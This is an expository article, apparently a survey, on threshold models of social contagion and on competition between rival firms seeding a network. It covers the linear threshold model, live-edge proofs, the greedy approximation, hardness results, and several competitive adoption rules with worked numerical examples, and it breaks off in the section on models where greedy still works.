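# Rival seeders in threshold models of social contagion: best responses, equilibria and the effect of network structure

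## How a threshold cascade works and how one planner seeds it

Threshold models of social contagion describe how a product, a habit or an idea spreads when each person takes it up only after enough others have. Social scientists built the first ones in the 1970s to explain riots and the racial tipping of neighbourhoods. Computer scientists later used them to study a planning problem in which a firm or a campaign wins over a few people directly, called seeds, and relies on the network to bring in the rest. When two or more firms seed the same network, the planning problem becomes a game, because each firm's best seeds depend on which seeds its rivals choose. Most of what theorists have proved about that game relies on results about a single planner.

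### From riots to seeds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. In his best-known example, 100 people are in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one rioter, although only one threshold in the crowd has changed. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by period t, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r.

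Granovetter credited the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose models of residential segregation gave each household a threshold for leaving a neighbourhood. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling solved for static equilibria in his 1978 treatment and found there could be several, whereas Granovetter started the process from zero and followed it until it stopped. Later work on cascades adopted Granovetter's approach.

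In Granovetter's square everybody watches everybody, but marketing research added a network in which people respond only to their neighbours. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson argued that a customer is worth more to a firm than the profit on her own purchases, since she may influence others to buy, and they may influence others in turn. They called the extra amount her network value. To estimate it, they took 2.8 million film ratings from a recommendation site and fitted a Markov random field, a joint probability distribution over everyone's purchases in which each person depends directly only on their neighbours. They then searched for the best people to market to by adding one customer at a time. Richardson and Domingos's follow-up paper, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, extended the approach and reduced the computation it required.

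Those models describe where purchases end up but not how they spread. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) studies the same planner's question but models the spread as a step-by-step threshold process. The fuller journal version, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), is the usual reference for the results.

### The process, and one run of it

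The linear threshold model represents people as n nodes in a network, joined by directed edges. An edge from u to v means that u influences v, and its weight, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly. The nodes with edges into v are its in-neighbours, and in the basic version the weights of those edges add up to at most 1. Each node also has a threshold, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The planner knows the network and the weights but not the thresholds, and picks k seeds, which adopt at the start. At every step, each remaining node adopts if the total weight of the edges from its adopting in-neighbours is at least its threshold. Adopters remain adopters, so the process must stop. The spread of a seed set S, written σ(S), is the expected number of adopters at the end, including the seeds.

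Take five nodes, and suppose the thresholds happen to come out as in the last column.

| Node | In-neighbours, with weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 0.50 |
| b | a (0.6) | 0.45 |
| c | a (0.3), b (0.5) | 0.70 |
| d | c (0.4), e (0.4) | 0.35 |
| e | d (0.5) | 0.80 |

The planner seeds a. At step 1, node b receives a weight of 0.6, which exceeds its threshold of 0.45, and adopts. Node c receives only 0.3 and does not adopt. At step 2, c receives a combined 0.8 from a and b, which exceeds its threshold of 0.70, and adopts. At step 3, d receives 0.4 from c and adopts. Node e then receives 0.5, short of its threshold of 0.80, so the cascade ends with four adopters. If b's threshold had been 0.65, b would not have adopted, c would never have received more than 0.3, and a would have been the only adopter. As in Granovetter's riot example, changing one threshold can stop the cascade,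 but here the node's position in the network also matters.

Because thresholds are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that a node's threshold is below the total weight of its adopting in-neighbours equals that total. If the weights sum to 0.8, for example, the probability is 0.8.

In the general threshold model, the influences on a node need not add up. Each node v has a function f of the set of its adopting in-neighbours, with values between 0 and 1, and adopts once f reaches its threshold. f can be any function that is zero for the empty set and never decreases as the set grows. The most important case besides the linear rule is the independent cascade model, which *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, a 2026 paper on fast seeding algorithms, still uses. In this model, each new adopter u gets one chance to convert each neighbour v that has not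 adopted, and succeeds with a fixed probability, independently of all other attempts. f is then one minus the probability that every attempt fails. If the numbers 0.3 and 0.5 on node c were success probabilities, c would adopt with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 once a and b had both tried, compared with 0.8 under the linear rule. The linear threshold and independent cascade models are similar and often share results, but they are not equivalent.

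### Live edges

Computing σ(S) by averaging over thresholds is awkward because one node's adoption changes the odds for the next. Kempe and colleagues instead have each node randomly keep at most one of its incoming edges before anything spreads. A node keeps the edge from u with probability equal to that edge's weight, and keeps none with the remaining probability. The kept edges are called live, and the adopters are all the nodes that a seed can reach along live edges. This set has the same probability distribution as the set of adopters in the threshold process.

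To see why, consider a node v that has not adopted yet, and suppose its in-neighbours that adopted in the latest step have total weight y and those that adopted earlier have total weight x. In the threshold process, v's threshold must be above x and is uniform between x and 1, so v adopts now with probability y/(1 − x). In the live-edge version, v's kept edge does not come from the earlier adopters, and given that, it comes from the latest ones with the same probability, y/(1 − x). The adoption probabilities therefore match at every step, so the final set of adopters has the same distribution in both processes. The independent cascade model also has a live-edge version, but there a separate coin flip decides whether each edge is live, so several live edges can enter one node.

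Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Limitations of Greed*, trace the linear version backwards, which makes it easy to compute with. A walk starts at the node in question and follows live edges against their direction. The node adopts if the walk reaches a seed before it runs out of edges or returns to a node it has already visited. With a as the only seed, b's walk reaches a with probability 0.6. Node c's walk goes straight to a with probability 0.3, or goes to b with probability 0.5 and from there to a with probability 0.6, for a total of 0.6. Node d's walk reaches a only through c, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, since a walk from d to e can only turn back to d. Node e's walk reaches a with probability 0.12. Adding these probabilities to 1 for the seed itself gives σ({a}) = 2.56.

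The main use of live edges is to prove two properties of σ. Spread is monotone, meaning that it never falls when the planner adds a seed, which is obvious in any threshold model. It is also submodular, meaning that an extra seed adds no more to a larger seed set than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols, σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T) whenever T contains S. In any one live-edge graph, v adds the nodes that it can reach and the existing seeds cannot, and having more seeds can only shrink that group. Since σ is an average over live-edge graphs, it is submodular too. In the example, node b has a spread of 1.8 on its own but adds only 0.72 when a is already a seed, because a would probably have activated b anyway.

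Under a single draw of thresholds, spread is still monotone but need not be submodular. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) has to work around this difficulty to design faster algorithms. For example, set the thresholds of b, c, d and e at 0.65, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90. Seeding a or b alone gives one adopter, but seeding both tips c and gives three. Adding b therefore gains one adopter when there are no other seeds and two when a is already seeded, the reverse of what submodularity requires. Diminishing returns in this model hold for spread averaged over threshold draws, because the thresholds are uniformly distributed.

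### Choosing the seeds greedily

Finding the best k seeds is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Kempe and colleagues show this for the linear threshold model. They take an undirected network, let influence run both ways along each edge, and give each node's in-neighbours equal weights that add up to 1. All n nodes adopt with certainty exactly when every edge has a seed on at least one end. If an edge has no seed on either end, both ends may have thresholds so close to 1 that neither can adopt before the other. A planner who could always find the best seeds could therefore decide whether k nodes can touch every edge of a network, which is the NP-complete vertex cover problem.

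In practice, a planner can use the greedy algorithm, which starts with no seeds and k times adds the node that raises σ the most. On the five-node network with k = 2, it first picks node a, for a spread of 2.56, and then node e, which adds 1.28 for a total of 3.84, the most of any pair. Choosing the two nodes with the highest individual spreads, a and b, would give only 3.28.

For any monotone, submodular and non-negative σ, greedy reaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best possible spread. The theorem dates from the 1970s. Let OPT be the best spread, and suppose greedy currently has the set S. By monotonicity, adding all k optimal seeds to S would bring the spread to at least OPT. By submodularity, the gains from adding each one alone to S sum to at least the gain from adding them together, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT.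 Greedy picks a node at least that good, so after k rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is less than OPT/e. The guarantee is 75 per cent for two seeds and falls towards 63 per cent as k grows.

Computing σ(S) exactly is intractable (#P-hard, the analogue of NP-hardness for counting problems) in both the linear threshold and the independent cascade models, but the planner can estimate it by simulation. Kempe and colleagues show that a number of runs proportional to n²/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor, is enough to estimate σ(S) to within a relative error of ε with high probability. The greedy algorithm's guarantee then weakens slightly to 1 − 1/e − ε, and the planner can make ε smaller by running more simulations. In Kempe and colleagues' experiments on collaboration networks, the greedy algorithm also clearly outperformed seeding the best-connected or most central people.

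How good the bound is depends on the diffusion rule. In the independent cascade model on directed networks, beating 1 − 1/e by any fixed margin is NP-hard, so greedy is about as good as any fast algorithm can be. Under the linear threshold rule, Schoenebeck and colleagues show that the greedy bound 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k is exact on directed networks, because there are instances on which greedy does no better. On undirected networks, Khanna and Lucier showed that greedy beats the bound under independent cascades by a constant that does not depend on k. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that greedy also beats it under linear thresholds, but by an amount that vanishes as k grows. Results for rival seeders also often hold for one diffusion rule and fail for a similar one.

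### From local rules to the whole network

Kempe and colleagues conjectured in 2003 that diminishing returns at each node are enough to give diminishing returns for the network, even without the linear rule. Mossel and Roch proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (2006). If thresholds are independent and uniform, and every node's function f is monotone and submodular, then σ is also monotone and submodular, so the greedy guarantee holds. The theorem also covers linear models whose incoming weights add up to more than 1, provided f is capped at 1.

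A proof using live edges cannot establish all of this. Kempe and colleagues describe a node with four in-neighbours, where the first two to adopt each have a 1/2 chance of converting it and the others have none. The node's chance of adopting is therefore 1/2 with one adopting in-neighbour and 3/4 with two, three or four. If a random choice of live edges reproduced these probabilities, the node would have to keep either no edges or at least three, because a third or fourth adopter never raises its chance of adopting, whichever in-neighbours adopted first. It would keep at least three edges with probability 3/4, so the average probability of an edge being live would be at least 9/16. But each in-neighbour alone converts the node with probability 1/2, so each edge would have to be live with probability exactly 1/2, which is a contradiction.

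Mossel and Roch instead compare four cascades, started from two arbitrary seed sets A and B, their intersection and their union. They link the random thresholds across the cascades so that every node reached from the intersection is also reached from both A and B, and every node reached from the union is also reached from A or B. Submodularity then follows by counting nodes. Using identical thresholds in all four cascades guarantees the first condition but can break the second, as in the example above, where a and b each failed to tip node c but together succeeded. So in the last stage, when the seeds only in B are added, they flip the thresholds in the cascades from B and from the union, replacing a high value with a correspondingly low one. A flipped uniform threshold is still uniform, so each cascade on its own has the same distribution as before. But if a node's high threshold kept A's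 seeds from activating it, B's seeds can now activate it easily.

### When the planner knows the thresholds

Knowing the thresholds in advance would help a planner with unlimited computing time, but fast algorithms then lose any performance guarantee. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2017) gives the simplest illustration, a person who needs exactly two adopting friends. The first friend adds nothing and the second causes the person to adopt, so returns rise before they fall. Seeds near each other mostly duplicate each other's effect when thresholds are random, but with fixed thresholds they may need to be close together to have any effect. The greedy algorithm evaluates one node at a time, so it can miss the value of the first seed in a useful pair.

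Kempe and colleagues show that when thresholds are fixed and known, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fraction of the largest possible spread, unless P = NP. In their construction, some nodes stand for sets and others for the elements of those sets, and an element adopts as soon as any set containing it does. An enormous number N of further nodes adopt only when all the elements have. If some k sets cover every element, seeding those sets wins all N nodes. Otherwise, the spread never gets beyond the set and element nodes. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the optimum in a network of n nodes, for any ε above zero, could tell these cases apart and so solve the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. When ε is small, that factor is close to the difference between winning everybody and winning one person.

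Mild departures from submodularity make the best spread nearly as hard to approximate. Schoenebeck and Tao consider a single rule for all nodes, with random thresholds, in which the second adopting neighbour has more effect than the first and each later one has less and less. They cite evidence of this pattern in online communities, viral marketing and Twitter. Approximating the best spread within any constant factor is NP-hard under this rule, however slightly the second neighbour's effect exceeds the first's. This is a worst-case result, and real networks may be easier, though Schoenebeck and Tao also prove strong hardness results for networks built from nested communities, which are meant to be realistic.

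Kempe and colleagues use the name "linear threshold model" for a model with random uniform thresholds. Cianfanelli, Messina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* that they use the same name for a model with arbitrary thresholds, like Granovetter's. When thresholds are given, researchers often look instead for the smallest seed set that converts the whole network, or for the cheapest way to lower people's thresholds, and these problems are also NP-hard.

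### Players, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player's best response is a strategy that gives that player the highest payoff, given the others' choices. *Viral Marketing and the Diffusion of Trends on Social Networks* (Wortman, 2008) uses the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow dirt road. Both must swerve, and they collide unless both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. Suppose the right-hand verge is smoother, so that swerving right together is worth 3 to each driver, swerving left together is worth 1, and a collision is worth 0. Each cell of the payoff table lists the first driver's payoff first.

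| | Second driver: right | Second driver: left |
|---|---|---|
| First driver: right | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First driver: left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each driver's best response is to match the other's choice of left or right. A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player from which nobody gains by changing alone. This game has two, right-right and left-left. Both drivers would prefer right-right, but left-left is also an equilibrium because a driver who moved to the right alone would cause a crash.

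Players may also randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses strategies with certain probabilities, and nobody can raise their average payoff by changing alone. If the second driver goes right with probability p, the first expects 3p from going right and 1 − p from going left. These are equal when p = 1/4, so each driver going right with probability 1/4 is a third equilibrium. Each driver then expects 3/4, less than in either pure equilibrium.

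Some games have no pure equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The loser always wants to switch, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose by tossing a fair coin. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Seeding games are finite, so each has at least one equilibrium, but not necessarily a pure one.

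In a seeding game, the players are the rival firms, a strategy is a set of seeds that the firm can afford, and the payoff is the expected number of people who end up with that firm's product. On a network of 1,000 nodes, a firm with ten seeds has about 2.6 × 10²³ strategies. That is too many to list in a payoff table, so it is important whether a method like the greedy algorithm can find a good reply to a rival's seeds. To calculate the payoffs, the model also needs rules for which product each person adopts, because thresholds determine only when they adopt.

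## Rules for deciding which rival wins a person

In all the models below, two rivals, Red and Blue, each promote a product, and a person adopts at most one of the two and never gives it up. The models differ on three points: which rival gets a person whom both seed, whether Red's and Blue's adopters count together towards a person's threshold, and which product a person picks once that threshold is reached. These details determine whether the greedy algorithm still finds a good reply to a rival's seeds, and how much total spread the rivals can lose by competing.

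### When both rivals seed the same person

Rivals who move at the same time cannot see each other's choices, so both may seed the same node. The simplest way to settle the tie is a fixed priority. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of a Competitive Diffusion Process over Social Networks* (Tzoumas, Amanatidis and Markakis, 2012) often uses a reputation ordering, in which everybody agrees on which product is better and that product wins every tie. Its framework also allows the rule to vary from node to node and to differ between shared seeds and ties that arise later. A fixed priority gives one firm an advantage, because the favored firm can take any node its rival seeds by seeding it too.

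*Competitive Contagion in Networks* (Goyal, Heidari and Kearns, 2014) generalizes the fair coin by letting a firm place several seeds on one node and win it with probability proportional to the seeds placed. If Red places three seeds on a node and Blue places one, Red wins it with probability 3/4. If each places one, each wins with probability 1/2, as with a fair coin. A firm therefore chooses how to divide its budget among nodes, not just which nodes to seed, and can place more seeds than its rival on an influential person.

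A proportional rule can also settle ties later in a cascade. *Online Competitive Influence Maximization* (2020) uses one for independent cascades, where several neighbours may convert a node at the same step. Each node's in-neighbours are put in a random order before the spread begins, and in a tie the node copies whichever tied neighbour comes first. If two Red neighbours and one Blue neighbour reach it at the same step, it becomes Red with probability 2/3. Since all the random choices are made before the spread, a proof can compare two seed sets under the same random draws.

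Some models rule out shared seeds. In Lu, Bonchi and colleagues' *The Bang for the Buck* (2013), the owner of the social network picks the seeds for all its client firms and never gives two firms the same node.

### Counting adopters together or separately

In *Threshold models for competitive influence in social networks*, Borodin, Filmus and Oren (2010) proposed several ways to extend the linear threshold model to rival seeders. Two of them, the weight-proportional and separated-threshold models, are still in use. The survey *Diffusion Models for Influence Maximization on Temporal Networks* (Zahoor, Gillani and Bashir, 2025) lists both.

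In the weight-proportional model, each node draws one random threshold, as before, and adopts a product once the total weight of its in-neighbours that have adopted either product reaches that threshold. Let W_R be the weight of the Red in-neighbours at that point and W_B the weight of the Blue ones. The node then picks Red with probability W_R/(W_R + W_B) and Blue otherwise. This suits a choice such as buying a first smartphone, where any friend who owns one makes the purchase more likely, and the mix of brands among friends affects only which brand a person buys.

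In the separated-threshold model, each node has two independent random thresholds, one for each product, and each edge has two weights, also one for each product. Only Red adopters count towards the Red threshold, and only Blue adopters towards the Blue one. The node adopts whichever product reaches its threshold first. If both do so at the same step, a fair coin flip breaks the tie. Because the weights can differ, one product may be more persuasive than the other along the same edge.

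When adopters of both products count together, the way the firms divide a given set of seeds has no effect on the total spread. Lu and colleagues point out that in the weight-proportional model, the number of people who adopt either product is exactly what a single planner would get from all the seeds combined, so the rivals compete for shares of a total that depends only on which nodes have seeds. When each product's adopters count separately, the division can change the total. Suppose a node has two in-neighbours with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for either product. If both are Red, the node adopts with probability 0.8. If one is Red and the other Blue, the probability that neither product reaches its threshold is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the node adopts with probability 0.65.

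Tzoumas and colleagues also count each product's adopters separately, but their nodes have a single threshold, which is fixed and known to the firms. A node can adopt Red once the weights from its Red in-neighbours add up to at least the threshold, and the same holds for Blue. Since the weights into a node add up to at most 1, both products can qualify at once only if the threshold is at most 1/2. A tie-breaking rule, usually the reputation ordering, then decides which one the node adopts. Under the reputation ordering nothing is random, so a firm's payoff is a whole number of adopters instead of an average. A firm can lose a node it would have won alone because the rival reaches the node first, wins a tie, or holds neighbours whose weight the firm needed.

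Borodin, Filmus and Oren also proposed the OR model, in which each product first spreads through the network as if the other did not exist. Each person whom both products reach then chooses between them. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Competitive Influence in Networks* (Borodin, Braverman and colleagues, 2012) uses a version in which a fair coin flip decides. Neither product can block the other's spread, so a person who ends up with Blue may have passed Red on to others, which cannot happen in the other models.

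### One node under three rules

Suppose a node v has a Red in-neighbour with weight 0.5 and a Blue in-neighbour with weight 0.3, and both were seeds.

Under the weight-proportional rule, v adopts with probability 0.8 and then picks Red with probability 5/8. So it becomes Red with probability 0.5, Blue with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.2.

Under the separated-threshold rule, Red alone reaches its threshold with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, Blue alone with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and both with probability 0.15. If both do, a coin flip decides between them, so v adopts Red with probability 0.425, Blue with probability 0.225, and otherwise neither.

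Under the fixed-threshold rule, the result depends on v's known threshold. If it is 0.3 or less, both products qualify and v adopts the one with the better reputation. If it is above 0.3 and at most 0.5, v becomes Red. If it is above 0.5, v adopts nothing, even though neighbours with a combined weight of 0.8 have adopted.

Even a small change to the tie-breaking rule affects these numbers. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) studies a campaign to contain a rumour. It uses separate thresholds, but the rumour wins every tie, which the paper justifies by psychological evidence that negative information has more influence. If Blue is the rumour, v becomes Red with probability 0.35. In *Learnability of Competitive Threshold Models* (Wang and Tong, 2022), the product with the larger total weight wins a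 tie, and if the weights are equal, the product listed first wins. That raises Red's chance to 0.5. Both papers call their model the competitive linear threshold model, so a reader cannot tell from the name which product wins a tie.

### Switching and selection functions

Goyal and colleagues split adoption into two decisions, whether to adopt and what to adopt, and allow a wide range of rules for each. Let α_R and α_B be the fractions of a node's neighbours who have Red and Blue, respectively, when its turn to update comes. The node adopts something with probability f(α_R + α_B), where f is the switching function, and otherwise stays as it is. If it adopts, it picks Red with probability g(α_R/(α_R + α_B)), where g is the selection function.

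The switching function f is increasing, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so nobody adopts without an adopting neighbour, and anyone whose neighbours have all adopted also adopts. The selection function g has g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. It treats the firms symmetrically, with g(y) + g(1 − y) = 1, so an even split among neighbours gives each firm an even chance.

Their main example of a switching function is f(x) = x^r. If a quarter of a person's neighbours have adopted, the person adopts with probability 1/2 when r = 1/2, 1/4 when r = 1 and 1/16 when r = 2. When r is below 1, the function is concave, so the first few adopting neighbours raise the probability most. When r is above 1, it is convex, so each additional adopter raises the probability by more than the one before. At very high r, the function approximates a sharp threshold.

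For selection they use the Tullock contest function, which economists use to model contests where spending more raises a player's chance of winning:

g(y) = y^s / (y^s + (1 − y)^s).

When s = 1, Red's chance equals its share of the adopting neighbours. If that share is three quarters, Red wins with probability 0.75 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 2 and about 0.63 at s = 1/2. Goyal and colleagues call the function polarising when s is above 1, because it favours the local majority, and equalising when s is below 1. The local majority's chance of winning approaches 1 as s grows, and selection approaches a fair coin flip as s falls to zero.

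Not every plausible rule splits in this way. The switching function depends only on the total share of adopters, so the division between Red and Blue cannot affect whether a person adopts. Goyal and colleagues give a counterexample in which a person with a fraction x of Red neighbours and y of Blue ones adopts Red with probability x(1 − y²) and Blue with probability y(1 − x²). The total probability of adoption is (x + y)(1 − xy), which is 0.8 if 80 per cent of the neighbours have Red and none have Blue, but 0.672 if 40 per cent have each. They also describe buyers who wait until one product is clearly winning locally. Such buyers might be more likely to adopt when 20 per cent of their neighbours have Red and none have Blue than when 40 per cent have each. The separated-threshold model does not split in this way either, because dividing the same weight between two products lowers the chance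 of adoption.

### Giving the latest adopters the deciding vote

The weight-proportional rule counts every adopting neighbour when a person chooses a product, whereas the K-LT model of Lu and colleagues (K companies, linear threshold) counts only those who adopted most recently. Each time step has two phases. In the first, a person becomes influenced once the total weight of all their adopting in-neighbours reaches their single random threshold. In the second, they choose among the products of the in-neighbours that adopted in the previous step, with probabilities proportional to those neighbours' weights. Lu and colleagues defend this rule with studies suggesting that influence fades quickly and that customers rely on recent information.

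Fotakis, Lykouris and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Maximization in Switching-Selection Threshold Models*, define a class of models that covers both rules. Each node draws one threshold at the start and adopts as soon as the value of its switching function reaches that threshold. The switching function may depend on the full history of the total weight of the node's adopting in-neighbours, and the selection function may depend on the separate histories for Red and Blue. If both functions are linear and use only the current totals, the result is the weight-proportional model. In the case they study most closely, the switching function is linear in the current total, but selection depends on the last step's adopters, as in K-LT. They divide shared seeds in proportion to the seeds placed.

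The two selection rules agree when all of a node's neighbours adopt at once, but they differ when neighbours adopt at different times. Suppose v's Red neighbour, with weight 0.5, is a seed and its Blue neighbour, with weight 0.3, adopts one step later. With probability 0.5, v's threshold is at most 0.5 and v becomes Red before Blue has any effect. With probability 0.3, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and v adopts only after its Blue neighbour does. In K-LT, v becomes Blue in this second case, so the chances are 0.5 for Red and 0.3 for Blue. In the weight-proportional model, v still becomes Red with probability 5/8 in this second case, so Red's chance is 0.5 + 0.3 × 5/8 = 0.6875 and Blue's is 0.1125.

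In K-LT, therefore, each neighbour wins v for its product with probability equal to its weight, regardless of the order in which the neighbours adopt. This lets Fotakis and colleagues reuse the live-edge construction, in which each node with a live edge now copies the product of the neighbour at the other end. The construction fails for the weight-proportional rule because an early adopter gets another chance to win the node when a later adopter pushes the node over its threshold.

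Because of that second chance, Blue's presence helps Red, which would otherwise win v with probability only 0.5. The weight-proportional model thus lacks competitiveness, the property that a player's spread never grows because a rival is present. Lu and colleagues consider such effects counter-intuitive and designed K-LT to avoid them. Whether they are a flaw depends on the market. Borodin, Braverman and colleagues accept that a competitor may help a firm by making a new technology more widespread, but expect rivals only to hurt each other once the technology is established, as with mobile phones.

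| Model | Thresholds | What triggers adoption | How the node picks a product | Ties and shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-proportional | One per node, random, kept | Combined weight of Red and Blue adopters | At random, by weight of all adopters | No ties after seeding |
| Separated-threshold | One per product, random, kept | One product's own weight | First product to reach its threshold | Fair coin for ties |
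| Fixed-threshold | One per node, given and known | One product's own weight | First product to reach the threshold | Usually the reputation ordering |
| OR | Those of the one-product model | Either product, spreading alone | After both have finished spreading | Fair coin in the simplest version |
| Switching-selection | None; a fresh draw at each update | f of the share of adopting neighbours | g of Red's share among them | Shared seeds in proportion to seeds placed |
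| History-dependent | One per node, random, kept | f of the record of total weight | g of each product's record | Shared seeds in proportion to seeds placed |
| K-LT | One per node, random, kept | Combined weight of Red and Blue adopters | At random, by weight of the last step's adopters | Seeds never overlap |

### Kept thresholds and fresh draws

The switching-selection model of Goyal and colleagues resembles a threshold model, since adopting with probability f(x) is the same as drawing a uniform threshold and adopting if f(x) reaches it. But a node in their model draws a new threshold every time it updates, while in the other random models each node draws one before the spread begins and keeps it.

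Whether a node keeps its threshold or draws a new one at each update matters only if it updates more than once. A node with a constant 0.5 of adopting weight and a kept threshold adopts with probability 0.5, however many times it updates, because a threshold that is too high at the first update stays too high. With fresh draws and f(x) = x, the same node has a 0.5 chance of adopting at each update, so it adopts within ten updates with probability above 0.999. If updates with fresh draws never stopped, every node in a connected network would eventually adopt, and the total number of adopters would no longer depend on the seeds.

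The update schedule is therefore an essential part of the switching-selection model. Nodes may update one at a time in random order or all at once, and the process may end at a deadline, such as the close of a firm's financial year. A schedule may also limit each node to a fixed number of updates or make a node immune after one failed exposure. The model of Fotakis and colleagues needs no schedule because each node adopts at the first step it can.

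Fresh draws can also remove the help that a rival gives. Suppose v has ten neighbours, of whom five are Red seeds and three turn Blue a step later, and f and g are both linear. At each update before v adopts, Red's chance of winning v is the chance that v adopts multiplied by Red's share of the adopters. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 before the Blue neighbours adopt and 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5 afterwards. After two updates, Red has won v with probability 0.75, whether or not Blue is present. After three, Red's chance is 0.875 without Blue but only 0.8 with it, because Blue may have won v at the second update.

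If v keeps its threshold, the same linear functions give the weight-proportional model, where Blue's arrival raises Red's chance of winning v from 0.5 to 0.6875. If v did not adopt at the first step, its threshold is above 0.5, so Red's weight alone can no longer win it. Blue's added weight can make v adopt, and the selection rule then gives v to Red more often than to Blue. If v instead draws a new threshold each time, Red keeps getting new chances to win it without Blue's weight.

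Goyal and colleagues prove that, with fresh draws, if a rival's presence never raises a firm's chance of winning a node at a single update, it never raises the firm's spread across the network. This holds for all the update schedules they consider. The example of v shows that it is false for kept thresholds. Results for kept thresholds do not automatically carry over to fresh draws either. Goyal and colleagues tried to apply Mossel and Roch's theorem, which assumes kept thresholds, but could not make it fit their model, partly because of the variety of schedules and partly because of the competition between products, so they wrote separate proofs.

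## Computing a best reply to a rival's seeds

Suppose Blue has already chosen its seeds and Red knows them. Finding Red's best response exactly is NP-hard, because the single planner's problem is the special case in which Blue has no seeds. Red can still run the greedy algorithm, but the 63 per cent guarantee requires Red's spread to be monotone and submodular in Red's own seeds while Blue's stay fixed, a condition that fails in several natural models.

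### A second chance from the rival

Under the weight-proportional rule, a rival's presence can increase a player's chance of winning a node. In the simplest case, a node v has two in-neighbours, each of weight 1/2. One is a Red seed, and the other turns Blue one step later if Blue is present. Red wins v with probability 1/2 if Blue is absent and 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 if Blue is present. If only the newest adopters determine which product v adopts, Red's chance stays at 1/2 even when Blue is present.

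Lu and colleagues use this network to illustrate the problem. The effect also works in reverse, so a new Red seed can give Blue a second chance to convert someone.

### Seeds that backfire and seeds that need each other

Borodin, Filmus and Oren found counterexamples to both monotonicity and submodularity under the weight-proportional rule, and concluded that the original greedy approach does not carry over. The two networks below show the same failures.

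To test monotonicity, suppose a node v has two in-neighbours, a Blue seed with weight 0.8 and a node u with weight 0.2. Another 200 people each give weight 0.5 to v and 0.5 to a node q. An existing Red seed turns q Red for certain, but only after v has had its effect. Red is considering one more seed, x, which would turn u Red at step 1 and has no other direct influence.

Without x, v becomes Blue with probability 0.8 and otherwise never adopts. If v is Blue, each of the 200 becomes Blue straight away with probability 0.5 and otherwise adopts when q's weight arrives, picking Red half the time, so Red's chance is 0.25. If v has not adopted, Red's chance is 0.5. Overall, each of the 200 becomes Red with probability 0.30. With x, v always adopts, because u's weight arrives at step 2 and pushes the total to 1. But v usually picks Blue then too, so it ends up Blue with probability 0.96 and Red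 with probability 0.04. Each of the 200 now becomes Red with probability 0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.28. Red gains 2.04 expected adopters from x, u and v but loses 4 among the 200, so it would have done better to leave the extra seed unused.

To test submodularity, suppose node t has two in-neighbours, m and z, each with weight 0.5. Blue's seed will convert m at step 1 unless Red seeds m first. Red can also seed a node y, which converts z through a short chain, but z's weight reaches t after m's. Edge weights are the same for both products. The table gives Red's chance of winning t.

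| Rule | Red seeds m | Red seeds y | Red seeds both | Gain from m without y | Gain from m with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-proportional | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Separated-threshold | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Newest adopters decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under the weight-proportional and separated-threshold rules, m is worth more to Red when Red also has y, the reverse of diminishing returns. Seeding m adds Red weight at t and removes a Blue neighbour that would have spoiled y's chances. He et al. give the same intuition for the separated-threshold model: one seed keeps people away from the rival, but Red may need a different seed to win them. An extra seed still can't reduce Red's spread in that model, because Red's adopters help only Red and hinder Blue.

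These failures are serious in the worst case. Borodin, Filmus and Oren prove that, for a broad family of competitive models, it is NP-hard to achieve an approximation factor better than the square root of the optimal spread. If the best reply would win 10,000 people, a factor of that size guarantees only 100, whereas the usual greedy guarantee, if it applied, would be about 6,300.

### Models where greedy still works

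The proof of diminishing returns for a single planner also works for Red if, with all the random draws fixed, each person has a list of nodes such that Red wins that person exactly when it seeds at least one node on the list.

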